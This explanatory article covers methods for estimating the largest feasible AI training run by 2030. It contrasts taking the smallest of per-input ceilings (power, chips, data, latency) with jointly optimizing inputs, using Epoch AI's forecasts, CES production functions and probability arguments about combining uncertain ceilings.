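# Estimating the largest feasible AI training run: the smallest ceiling or a joint optimization

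## Two ways to estimate the largest feasible training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs, and measure hardware speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest run it had recorded was for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

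The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists bottlenecks in data or energy among the things that could slow AI progress before 2030. A forecast of the largest feasible training run estimates how large a run such limits would allow. Forecasters usually estimate a ceiling for each input, meaning the largest run that input would allow if every other input were plentiful, and then take the smallest. This is a minimum-of-ceilings estimate. A joint optimization instead models a developer who chooses all the inputs together to get the largest run, or the best model, from what is available. The two methods can give quite different answers from the same facts about supply.

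### What a run consumes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. That gives the standard formula

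C = 6ND

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Take Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts its run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by the formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Chips perform all those operations, so C is also the product of the number of chips, the peak FLOP/s of each chip, the fraction of that peak they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision Meta used, so the chips ran at around 38% of their peak, which is normal. Because the H100 is common, forecasters count other chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing rate.

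The chips used in a training run determine how much electricity it needs. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so Meta's cluster needed about 27 megawatts. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and a cost of $490 million, but warns that these numbers are based largely on vague public statements by xAI.

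In the formula, compute is proportional to training time, so a developer who trains for twice as long gets twice the compute from the same chips and power connection. Companies don't train for years because better chips and methods keep arriving, and a run that started too early would end up behind one that started later. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely.

Communication is the least obvious input. The thousands of chips sharing the work must exchange intermediate results at every layer of the model and combine their corrections to the model after every batch of data. They process the batches one after another, so communication delays add up, and beyond some point more chips cannot shorten the run. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but past a certain size, enlarging a batch adds little to what the model learns from it.

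### Feasible for whom, and measured in what

An estimate of the largest feasible run by 2030 has to specify which developer would carry it out. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate assumed that the best-supplied company in the United States could put about 26% of all AI chips into one run, with a range of 16% to 40%. The central figure comes from Google's share of the world's stock, about a third, and a guess that a company would use 80% of its chips for training. Changes in a company's share can greatly affect the estimate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's total compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027. Growth in the world's stock accounts for about tenfold of this, and the company's growing share for the remaining factor of about four, so a projection that held the share fixed would show only about tenfold growth.

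The largest feasible run also depends on the budget. Epoch AI estimated what would be technically possible and put the price of the necessary cluster in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but left open whether anyone would pay for it. A government might. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that spending $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of American GDP that NASA received at the height of the Apollo program, would buy a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about two years ahead of the trend. Like most such forecasts, the calculation counts only the final run, but Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release. So even a developer with a known stock of chips has to decide how much of it to use for the final run.

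FLOP are easy to count, but developers want a good model, and a common measure of that is the loss, a score for the model's prediction errors (lower is better). The same compute can train a big model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal ratio is the number of tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put it at about 20. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N², or equally C = 0.3D², so twice the text supports four times the compute.

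Developers don't always follow the ratio. By the figures above, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly double the recommended number. One reason to train a smaller model on more tokens is that it costs less to run afterwards. A developer short of text would instead train a larger model on fewer tokens than the ratio recommends.

This last possibility shows how much the choice of unit matters. Under C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed stock of text can still make the model a hundred times larger and use a hundred times the FLOP on the same text. Data therefore limits FLOP only if the forecaster requires the compute-optimal ratio, and the reason to require it is to get a better model. A forecast of "the largest run in FLOP" that includes a data ceiling is already partly a forecast about model quality.

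### One hundred units of power, three hundred chips

The two methods give different estimates in a hypothetical case where a developer owns 300 chips but has only enough power to run 100 of them at full speed. If one chip at full speed produces one unit of compute, the power ceiling is 100 units and the chip ceiling is 300. The minimum-of-ceilings estimate is therefore 100 units, with the other 200 chips idle.

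However, chips lose proportionally less speed than power when an operator reduces their power. Suppose a chip at half power runs at 0.7 of its full speed, and full and half are the only settings. The developer can then run 200 chips at half power, drawing the same electricity as before and delivering 200 × 0.7 = 140 units.

The forecaster's power ceiling of 100 units was too low, since the power supports 140 units when chips are plentiful. But correcting that ceiling does not make the minimum reliable. Suppose the developer has only half as many chips, or 150. The ceilings are then 140 units for power and 150 for chips, so the minimum is 140. But the developer can reach only 120 units, by running 50 chips at full power and 100 at half power (50 + 70 = 120). When the ceilings allow for every adjustment, their minimum is never too low, but it is sometimes too high because each ceiling assumes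 a plentiful supply of the other input. The minimum comes out too low when the forecaster builds each ceiling on a fixed recipe, such as full power for every chip or 20 tokens for every parameter, as forecasters often do in practice.

A constraint is binding if relaxing it a little raises the output. In the 150-chip case, one more chip would add 0.4 units of output, and one more unit of power would add 0.6. Economists call these gains the shadow prices of the inputs. Both are above zero, so both constraints bind and neither is the only bottleneck. Ecologists call this co-limitation, a term that also covers cases where output rises only if both inputs increase together. With 300 chips, another chip would add nothing, so its shadow price is zero.

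### The elasticity of substitution

The general tool for such trade-offs is the production function, which gives the maximum output from each combination of inputs. In the example, the inputs are chips and power, and the output is compute.

If a developer loses a little power, it needs extra chips to keep output the same. The number of extra chips per unit of power lost is the replacement rate, which usually rises as power gets scarcer because each further cut is harder to offset. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of chips to power divided by the percentage change in the replacement rate. For a buyer who minimizes cost, the replacement rate equals the price of power divided by the price of chips. So if σ is 0.5 and power becomes 10% more expensive relative to chips, the buyer shifts to about 5%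 more chips per unit of power. If σ is 0, the buyer does not shift at all.

Most modellers assume that σ is the same everywhere and use the CES function, whose initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credits a paper by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow with making it popular. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ it reads

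Y = [a·x₁^ρ + (1 − a)·x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is the output, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and one unit of each input is the amount that one unit of output requires. The parameter ρ is σ rewritten in a form that makes the algebra simpler.

| σ | ρ | What the function becomes |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | very large and negative | the smaller input sets the output (fixed proportions, or Leontief) |
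| 0.5 | −1 | a weighted harmonic mean, which the smaller input dominates |
| 1 | 0, as a limit | x₁^a · x₂^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas function |
| 2 | 0.5 | either input alone can produce something |
| infinite | 1 | a weighted sum, in which the inputs replace each other at a constant rate |

When σ is close to 0, the sum of powers approximates a minimum because a large negative power makes small numbers count for far more than big ones. Take inputs of 1 and 3, the proportions in the example, and σ = 0.1, so that ρ = −9. Raised to the power −9, the 1 stays 1 and the 3 shrinks to about one twenty-thousandth, so the abundant input adds almost nothing to the sum. The outer exponent then reverses the inner one and, with equal weights, gives 1.08, which is close to the scarce input. As σ falls towards 0, the result approaches exactly 1, whatever the weights. A minimum-of-ceilings estimate with fixed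 recipes is therefore also a production function with σ set to 0, though its users often don't say so.

Values of σ between 0 and 1 are the most relevant here. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the function to the computing power and human labour used in AI research. Their argument depends on the fact that when σ is below 1, increasing one input while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a limit. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited chips could at most double the output of a fixed power supply. A forecaster can therefore believe in bottlenecks and still think the simple minimum is off by a factor of two.

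The CES function assumes that σ is constant. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation*, a 2016 critique of climate-economy models, argues that this misdescribes substitution between technologies, which tends to get easier as the newer one spreads. (The paper also writes σ = 1/(1 + ρ), which flips the sign of ρ.) The invented chips break the assumption as well. With 100 units of power and between 100 and 200 chips, chips and power replace each other at a steady rate, as if σ were infinite. Past 200, the chips have no lower setting and σ drops to 0, so a single σ can only be an average over a range.

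A training run also has more than two inputs, and the plain CES function would give every pair of them the same σ. Chips and power are very unlikely to have the same σ as chips and text. The usual remedy is to nest one CES function inside another. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an economics paper, combines labour and AI capital in an inner function, then combines the result with physical capital under a separate elasticity. For a training run, the inner function could combine chips and power into compute, and the outer function could combine compute with data.

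### Two errors with opposite signs

The minimum-of-ceilings method can go wrong in two ways. The first is to ignore substitution, which makes the estimate too low. In the example, the forecaster reports 100 when 140 is possible, an underestimate of 29%. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 is the best-known work of this kind. Epoch notes that developers short of text could train larger models on the same data, but it sets this aside for simplicity. Elsewhere, it reasons that developers short of power would train for longer.

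The other error is to report the smallest of the ceilings' central estimates, which is too high because the ceilings are uncertain. Suppose there are two independent ceilings, each as likely to lie above 100 as below. The smallest central estimate is 100, but the run can exceed 100 only if both ceilings do, which happens one time in four. With four such ceilings, it happens one time in sixteen. The bias is smaller if the ceilings tend to rise and fall together. A forecaster can avoid it by simulating the ceilings and taking the minimum in each draw, as Epoch AI does when it combines its limits on power and on bandwidth between data centers.

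The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so an estimate with both may be close to the truth by luck, and correcting only one can make it less accurate.

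## Turning each input into a ceiling

Epoch AI's August 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, is the standard example of how forecasters build ceilings. When it came out, the largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year, which would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The report examines whether latency or a shortage of power, chips or data would stop that growth sooner. For the physical inputs, it projects the supply in 2030, estimates how much of it one developer could put into one run, and converts that amount into FLOP.

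| Limit | What one run could have in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, spread over many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Power, at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Bandwidth between data centers | 4 to 20 petabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
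| Latency | a delay of 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Each range is an 80% interval, meaning the forecaster gives it an 80% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, so the existing trend could continue until then. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Power seemed likely to limit training runs first, followed by chips.

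### Power

The calculation begins with American data centers, which in 2024 could draw about 40 GW at full load. Epoch AI judged from utilities' plans and analysts' forecasts that this capacity could grow by 10% to 30% a year. At a central rate of 15%, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. But ordinary websites and cloud computing took 37 of the 40 GW in 2024 and, growing at 8% a year, would take about 60 GW in 2030. That leaves 30 GW for AI, of which the leading developer could put about 26%, or 8 GW, into one run.

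To turn gigawatts into FLOP, first divide by 1,700 watts per H100, which gives 4.7 million chips. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, so the same power would run about 19 million H100-equivalents. It also expected developers to train with 8-bit numbers, a coarser format in which an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice its speed in the 16-bit format that Meta used for Llama 3.1. If the chips reach 40% of their peak and the run lasts six months (about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds), the result is

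19 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

which is close to the headline figure.

The 30 GW for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, so it depends heavily on the growth rate. With the other figures unchanged, total growth of 10% a year would leave AI about 12 GW, and 20% would leave about 60 GW. The growth rates are mostly forecasts of what utilities will build, which may be less than they could build if paid to. Epoch AI accepts that this makes its figure conservative.

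No single site was likely to supply enough power for the upper part of the 2 to 45 GW range, so a run of that size would have to span several data centers. Developers already train models across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. Each data center processes part of every batch, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model.

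The distance between data centers matters little. On an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber joining the main American hubs, each exchange of corrections would take 110 milliseconds to travel, so a 300-day run could fit in 240 million exchanges, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The volume of data is a bigger problem because the sites must exchange a correction for every parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single high-end network switch of 2024 would need about five seconds per exchange, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, this limit rises in proportion to the bandwidth. Epoch AI expected each pair of data centers to use 8 to 32 switches by 2030, and each switch to be 7 to 17 times as fast as in 2024. The extra fiber would cost little compared with the chips.

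The alternative is to put everything on one campus. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and press reports described a Microsoft and OpenAI campus that might need 5 GW by 2030. With 2030 chips, 5 GW would support about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 2 × 10²⁹ in a little over 300 days.

Epoch AI combined these three limits with the rule

power ceiling = the higher of (campus, the lower of (distributed power, bandwidth))

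and applied it to each simulated case. A distributed run needs both power and bandwidth, so the lower of the two limits it. But a developer with poor connections between sites can use a single campus, so the better of the two arrangements sets the ceiling. Suppose that in one case distributed power allows 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, bandwidth allows 5 × 10²⁸ and the best campus allows 1 × 10²⁹. The rule gives 1 × 10²⁹, whereas the plain minimum of the three would be half that. So even the best-known minimum-of-ceilings estimate contains a small joint optimization, in which the developer chooses between two ways of getting power. The choice is all or nothing, though. The rule leaves out mixtures, such as a large campus with a few smaller sites nearby.

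### Chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Joining them requires advanced packaging. Logic dies were plentiful in 2024, because the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. But packaging and memory were scarce. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a month by the end of 2024, and planned 60% annual growth through 2026. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the number of chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that new chips would get 44% faster each year.

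A rough calculation starts with 2 million H100s produced in 2024 and assumes that production grows by 60% a year. Chips also get faster, so the computing power produced grows 2.3-fold each year, and total production from 2024 to 2030 comes to about 530 million H100-equivalents. One developer's 26% share would be about 137 million. If production grew by 35% a year, the rate Epoch AI inferred from TSMC's own demand forecast, the developer would have about 57 million. The full simulation gives a central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a run of a little over four months.

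That is more than four times the headline figure, but the chip ceiling by design excludes limits on electricity. Even at four times today's efficiency, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 40 GW, which is near the top of the range for power and about five times its central value.

Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC's most advanced production lines make only AI chips until 2030. The ceiling then rises to between 1 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This isn't a forecast, but it has a partial precedent, since Apple bought about 90% of the output of TSMC's newest line in 2023.

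### Data

Epoch AI estimated that the public, indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, roughly 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 0.3D² gives a ceiling of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for text alone. This central estimate assumes that training on the same text several times multiplies the supply by five and that the poor quality of much of the web divides it by five, so the two adjustments cancel out.

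The web should grow by about half by 2030, and models can also learn from pictures and video. The internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens of text, which adds about 400 trillion tokens and nearly doubles the total. It calls this conversion rate an extremely rough guess, with a plausible range of 2 to 290 tokens. The compute a dataset can support grows with the square of its size. Combined with 500 trillion tokens of text, a rate of 290 gives nearly 12 times as many tokens as a rate of 2 and supports about 140 times as much compute.

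The squaring is also why data has the widest range of the four inputs. The top of the token range is 50 times the bottom, but the FLOP ceiling varies by a factor of about 3,000. The top of the range assumes high estimates for almost everything: 2 quadrillion tokens of text, 4 quadrillion from images and video, a doubling of both by 2030, and ten passes over the fifth of the material that survives filtering.

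The forecast left out synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate for training, because the evidence for it was mixed in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that generating enough good data for a new model might take about as much compute as training it. If synthetic data works at scale, a developer short of text could use compute to generate more, so the shortage would increase the compute needed instead of capping the size of the training run.

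### Latency

A model consists of layers that work one after another, each using the output of the one before. If t is the shortest time a batch can spend on one layer, including the work of calculating corrections, then a model with L layers needs at least t × L for each batch. Training on D tokens in batches of B tokens takes D/B batches, also one after another. The training time T is therefore at least

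T = t × L × D / B

To get a ceiling from the formula, Epoch AI needed a value for each term. Each layer requires four matrix multiplications in sequence, and calculating the corrections takes the number to eight. Even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds to start and finish, and the chips in a server need another 9.2 microseconds to share the result. Eight times 13.7 is 110 microseconds, which the calculation rounds up to 120. For B, it uses 60 million tokens, the rumored batch size of GPT-4. Larger models have more layers, and the models in DeepMind's Chinchilla study roughly follow L = 0.088 × N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters. With D = 20N, the formula becomes

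T = t × 0.088 × N^0.27 × 20N / B

Setting T to nine months and solving for N gives about 700 trillion parameters. Such a model would have around 900 layers, so each batch would take about a tenth of a second. Training would require about 230 million batches. The run would total 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, since C = 120N².

That result assumes all the chips working on one multiplication sit in the same server. A model this large would need more than one server, and messages between servers are slower. In Epoch AI's example, about 16 servers exchange results after each multiplication, which raises t to 400 microseconds and lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

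Batch size is the least certain input to the calculation. With everything else fixed, the batch size B is proportional to N^1.27, where N is the number of parameters, and compute is proportional to N², so doubling the batch size triples the ceiling. The final range assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the cube root of N, an assumption Epoch AI describes as speculative. But even the bottom of that range is 15 times the headline estimate, so latency would have to be much worse than expected to limit a run in 2030.

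### Assumptions the ceilings share

Several ceilings depend on the same assumptions, so an error in one assumption can shift more than one ceiling. Run length affects the most ceilings. Epoch AI assumed a run of two to nine months. Doubling the length doubles the power, chip and bandwidth ceilings, triples the latency ceiling, and leaves the data ceiling unchanged.

The developer's share of supply affects both the power and chip ceilings. Epoch AI had little information on who controlled the power, so it used Google's share of the chips for both. Google probably had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, out of 1.5 to 3.5 million worldwide. Both ceilings also depend on the assumption that 80% of a company's chips are free for training. That figure comes from assuming that running last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and that training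 compute grows fourfold a year. Training then uses four-fifths of this year's total.

Better chips raise three ceilings. Chips that do more work per watt raise the power ceiling, and faster chips raise the chip ceiling. Faster chips also raise the latency ceiling, because a run of a given size needs fewer of them and they spend less time exchanging results.

These links make the ceilings interdependent. If runs turn out to be short, the power and chip ceilings both fall, so a forecaster who treated them as independent would underestimate the chance that both are low. Epoch AI allowed for some of this by linking the inputs in its simulation, for instance by making longer runs more likely when power or chips grow quickly. Run length and the developer's share multiply the power and chip ceilings equally, so they can't change which of the two is lower. They can change whether the power or chip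 ceiling is above the data ceiling, which doesn't depend on run length or the developer's share.

### What the 2024 ceilings leave out

The most important omission is willingness to spend. Epoch AI discussed why investors might pay for such a large run but did not make money a fifth ceiling. It estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 30 million H100-equivalents for three months, at a hardware cost of around $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. On these figures, each $100 billion of hardware provides about 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months, so a company unwilling to spend more than $50 billion would be limited to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of Epoch's headline figure.

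More money would also raise the power ceiling, which assumes that supply grows only as forecast. A developer could pay for new power plants, and by 2030 powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Gas and solar plants can be built in less than two years, but connecting them takes longer. The average wait for a grid connection had reached five years, and a new transmission line typically takes about ten, so Epoch AI did not count on extra supply. Because the headline estimate leaves out money, it is too high if investors hesitate and possibly too low if they are determined.

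Other omissions affect individual ceilings. The power figures cover only the United States, while the chip figures cover world production. The data ceiling assumes that models use every parameter on every token, but many modern models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters each time. Sparse models could exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less. The forecast also leaves out the option of training a larger model on the same data, which would use more compute. Epoch AI did not include the time chips spend waiting for numbers from memory, although it expected this to be a bigger problem than latency on existing hardware.

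### Newer figures and the inputs they replace

Many of the newer estimates are of demand. They extend the trend in training compute and calculate what it would require. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) finds that a run could need 8 GW by 2030. In *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper written with EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, Epoch AI forecasts 4 to 16 GW but says it does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends the trend to about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 GW and finds no clear obstacle as long as investment keeps growing. None of these figures is a ceiling, but the reports contain newer inputs for the 2024 calculation.

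Two inputs to the power estimate have changed in opposite directions. Epoch AI now considers more than 50 GW of AI capacity plausible in the United States by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 calculation, so a 26% share would be 13 GW instead of 8. But runs are not getting longer as quickly as expected. The 2024 report projected that they would triple in length by 2030, while the white paper projects growth of only 10% to 20% a year, and *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs have settled at around two months. With the other assumptions unchanged, 13 GW supports about 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days and 1.3 × 10²⁹ in two months. The central power estimate therefore hardly changes if runs last 100 days, but falls by almost half if they last two months.

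Better chips could raise it again. The 2024 report assumed that work per watt would improve by 28% a year, or 4.4-fold over six years. Counting only the leading AI chips, Epoch AI now finds 40% a year, or 7.5-fold over six years. The record for power at one data center is also rising, and has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, it would go from 1 GW to 5 GW in just under two years.

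Newer evidence suggests that chip supply will now be harder to expand. In 2024, much of the increase in high-bandwidth memory came from production lines that had been making ordinary memory. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, reports that four chip designers took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Little packaging and memory is left to take from other customers, so further growth depends on new factories, which take years to build.

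Some analysts now reverse Epoch AI's order of constraints. In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, and says that power in the United States will not be a problem. His view is informed, since he runs SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose data center figures Epoch AI used in 2024. But the chip ceiling would fall only if ASML's output held chip production below the 2024 projection.

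Estimates of the available data have changed less. *AI in 2030* puts the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens, which by C = 0.3D² supports between 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its estimates for images, audio and video are more optimistic, and suggest that these might multiply the stock by ten or more. A tenfold increase would raise both ends of the FLOP range a hundredfold, if models learn as much from such data as from text.

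The developer's share now looks like the most doubtful of the 2024 inputs. It assumed that 80% of the leading developer's compute could go to training, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to serve its models, which leaves 56% for training and experiments together. Even if every experiment stopped for the final run, the leading developer's share would be about 18% of world supply, not 26%. *AI in 2030* puts leading runs in practice much lower, at about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. That figure reflects what companies chose to do rather than the most they could do, but it shows how much they would have to change to reach the 2024 ceilings.

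Comparing growth in training compute with growth in installed computing power also helps check how long the trend can last. Epoch AI expects installed computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year, roughly in line with the recent past. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total six times the middle of the 2024 report's starting range, two years later. If training compute grows fourfold a year and runs stay the same length, a leading run's share of installed computing power rises from 2.5% in 2025 to about 40% in 2030, the top of the range assumed in 2024. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share passes 100% by 2030.

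In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues consider fivefold annual growth technically feasible until around 2030, which would make the largest runs about 3,000 times bigger than those of 2025. The 2024 report tested only fourfold growth. From the same starting point, fivefold growth would lead to about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly four times the headline estimate but still inside the 80% intervals for power and chips. Reaching that level would require faster chip production or longer runs.

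Bengio and colleagues also treat investment as a possible ceiling. They put the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They argue that if AI products don't earn enough to justify this spending, companies may cut back sharply, and growth in training compute would slow well before power or chips ran out. *AI in 2030* names investment as the key uncertainty, but finds that spending plans already support the trend until 2028.

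## Combining uncertain ceilings into one forecast

The smallest central estimate among Epoch AI's 2024 ceilings is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the middle of the range for power. That number is too high as a forecast of the largest feasible run whenever the ceilings are uncertain. The size of the overestimate depends on how wide the ranges are and how closely the ceilings are linked.

### Multiplying the chances

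The median of the smallest ceiling is at or below the lowest of the four ceilings' medians, however the ceilings depend on one another. Suppose power has the lowest median. The smallest ceiling exceeds that value only when all four ceilings do, and the power ceiling does so only half the time. The smallest ceiling therefore exceeds it at most half the time, so its own median can't be higher.

If the ceilings are independent, the forecaster can also calculate the gap. Let S₁(x) be the probability that the first ceiling allows a run of x FLOP or more, S₂(x) the same for the second, and so on. Statisticians call these survival probabilities. The probability that every ceiling allows the run is their product:

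S(x) = S₁(x) × S₂(x) × … × Sₙ(x)

The median of the smallest ceiling is the run size that has a 50% chance of falling below every ceiling. If four ceilings are independent and have the same distribution, each must have an 84% chance (the fourth root of one half) of exceeding that size, so the median of the smallest ceiling is at the 16th percentile of any single ceiling.

The effect in FLOP depends on how uncertain the ceilings are. If four ceilings had the same median, and each had an 80% interval from half to twice that median, the median of their minimum would be about 40% lower. The interval for power is much wider, from a tenth of its median to ten times its median. If all four intervals were that wide, the median of the minimum would be 83% below the median of each ceiling.

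### A worked example with four intervals

The real ceilings differ, so each needs its own distribution. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ceiling follows a normal bell curve, is a convenient approximation. It suits ceilings because each is a product of several uncertain factors, such as growth rates, efficiency and run length, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. On the log scale, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median. For power, the interval from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP gives a median of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and one standard deviation is a factor of six.

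The figures below come from applying the same steps to the other three intervals. Epoch AI did not report these figures; they are calculated from the published ranges, assuming the ceilings are independent.

| Ceiling | Median (FLOP) | One standard deviation | Chance that it allows 2 × 10²⁹ | How often it is the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ | a factor of 6 | 50% | 59% |
| Chips | 7 × 10²⁹ | a factor of 4.6 | 80% | 23% |
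| Data | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | a factor of 24 | 82% | 17% |
| Latency | 1.7 × 10³¹ | a factor of 3.9 | 99.9% | under 1% |

The chance that all four ceilings allow 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 0.50 × 0.796 × 0.816 × 0.999, or about 32%. The median of the minimum is 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, half the lowest of the four medians, and the minimum's 80% interval runs from 1.2 × 10²⁸ to 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The top of that interval is less than a third of the top of power's range, because plentiful power doesn't help much if chips or data run short.

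The data ceiling has a surprisingly large effect. Its median is 17 times that of the power ceiling, but its range is so wide that it is the lowest of the four in 17% of cases. Without it, the median of the minimum would be 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Leaving out only the latency ceiling would barely change the forecast.

Two simplifications make these figures slightly too low. Epoch AI's central estimate for the chip ceiling is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, slightly above the middle of its interval, and using that estimate raises the 32% to 34%. The example also uses only the range for power spread over many sites, leaving out bandwidth and the single-campus option. If those three parts were independent, the full rule for the power ceiling would raise the median of the minimum to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the chance of reaching 2 × 10²⁹ to 36%. The true gain is probably smaller, because if there were little power for distributed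 training, campuses would probably be smaller too.

Epoch AI nevertheless wrote that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP "will likely be feasible" by 2030. It explains how it simulated each ceiling but describes no final step that takes the lowest of the four in each simulated case, and the headline figure matches the middle of the range for power. Taken at face value, the published intervals don't support "likely". But Epoch called its supply estimates conservative. If they are, the true ranges are higher, and the chance that such runs are feasible could well be above 50%.

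### When the ceilings move together

Independence is a strong assumption. An investment boom would pay for both power plants and chip factories, and a crash would stop both. The next table uses the same four lognormal ceilings to show how much such links narrow the gap.

| How the ceilings are related | Median of the smallest ceiling (FLOP) | Chance that all four allow 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 32% |
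| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 43% |
| Perfectly linked | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 50% |

Perfectly correlated ceilings are always at the same percentile of their own ranges, so when power is at its median, the other three are at theirs. The lowest median is the right answer only in that case. A forecaster who reports it is implicitly assuming perfect correlation, which is hard to believe of ceilings such as the supply of electricity and the supply of text.

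Ceilings can also move in opposite directions, which puts the chance below 32%. The chance is lowest if no two shortfalls ever coincide, because their probabilities then add up to 89%, leaving an 11% chance that all four ceilings allow the run. Someone who knew the four ranges but not how the ceilings are linked could say only that the chance is between 11% and 50%.

Epoch AI linked the inputs to the ceilings, not the ceilings themselves, using a Gaussian copula. A copula is a rule for how uncertain quantities move together that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged. Each simulated case takes three steps:

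1. The program draws one number per input from normal distributions that have the chosen correlations.
2. It converts each number to a percentile, so that 0 becomes the 50th percentile and −1.28 the 10th.
3. It looks up the value at that percentile in the input's own distribution. Epoch AI used metalog distributions, flexible curves that it fitted to its guesses for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

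The correlations are rank correlations (Spearman's rho), which depend only on the order of the values, so converting the values to percentiles doesn't change the correlations. The correlation between growth in power and growth in chip production is set to 0.5, so when power growth is at its 10th percentile, chip growth is typically at about its 25th.

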